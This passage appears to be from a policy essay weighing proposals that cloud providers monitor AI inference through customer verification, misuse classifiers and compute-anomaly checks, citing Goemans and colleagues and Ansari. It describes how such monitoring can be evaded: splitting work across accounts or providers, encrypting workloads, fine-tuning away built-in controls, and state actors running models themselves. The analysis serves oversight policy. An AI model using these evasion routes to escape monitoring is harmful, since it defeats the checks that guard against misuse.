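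Privacy is a more serious objection to the proposals for cloud companies. Goemans and colleagues consider having these companies verify customers' identities, scan some activity for signs of misuse, and look for unusual amounts of inference. They think these methods would work best together. If a classifier flagged dangerous content and that customer's computing use suddenly rose, the company could inspect a limited set of records, unless the customer was verified and had a legitimate reason.

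Ansari explains why monitoring inference is harder than monitoring training. A company that rents out chips for training has a few large customers with long jobs, while inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software. Reading those requests also reveals far more about individuals than monitoring training does. Customers who rent chips to run their own models may encrypt their work, and Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring them at the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable.

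Monitoring for unusual computing use may not help either. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network cost $168, which would not stand out among companies that use coding agents all day. Monitoring would be more useful for catching someone who attacked thousands of targets from one account, but that person could spread the work over many accounts or providers.

Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 already had the necessary technology in commercial use. This rating covers only whether the technology exists and assumes that the company running the model cooperates. None of the 20 was adequate against a state that ran the model itself. Fine-tuning could also remove controls built into a model, but controls on the platform could remain.

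Goemans and colleagues accept many of these objections, and agree that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold or token budget can achieve. They want to add to model testing, not replace it. They argue for starting now because new controls take years to develop, and waiting until the existing ones had clearly failed would leave nothing ready to use. This is a good argument for research and trials, but a weaker one for making cloud companies monitor their customers immediately, because nobody has yet shown that the monitoring would catch many attackers.
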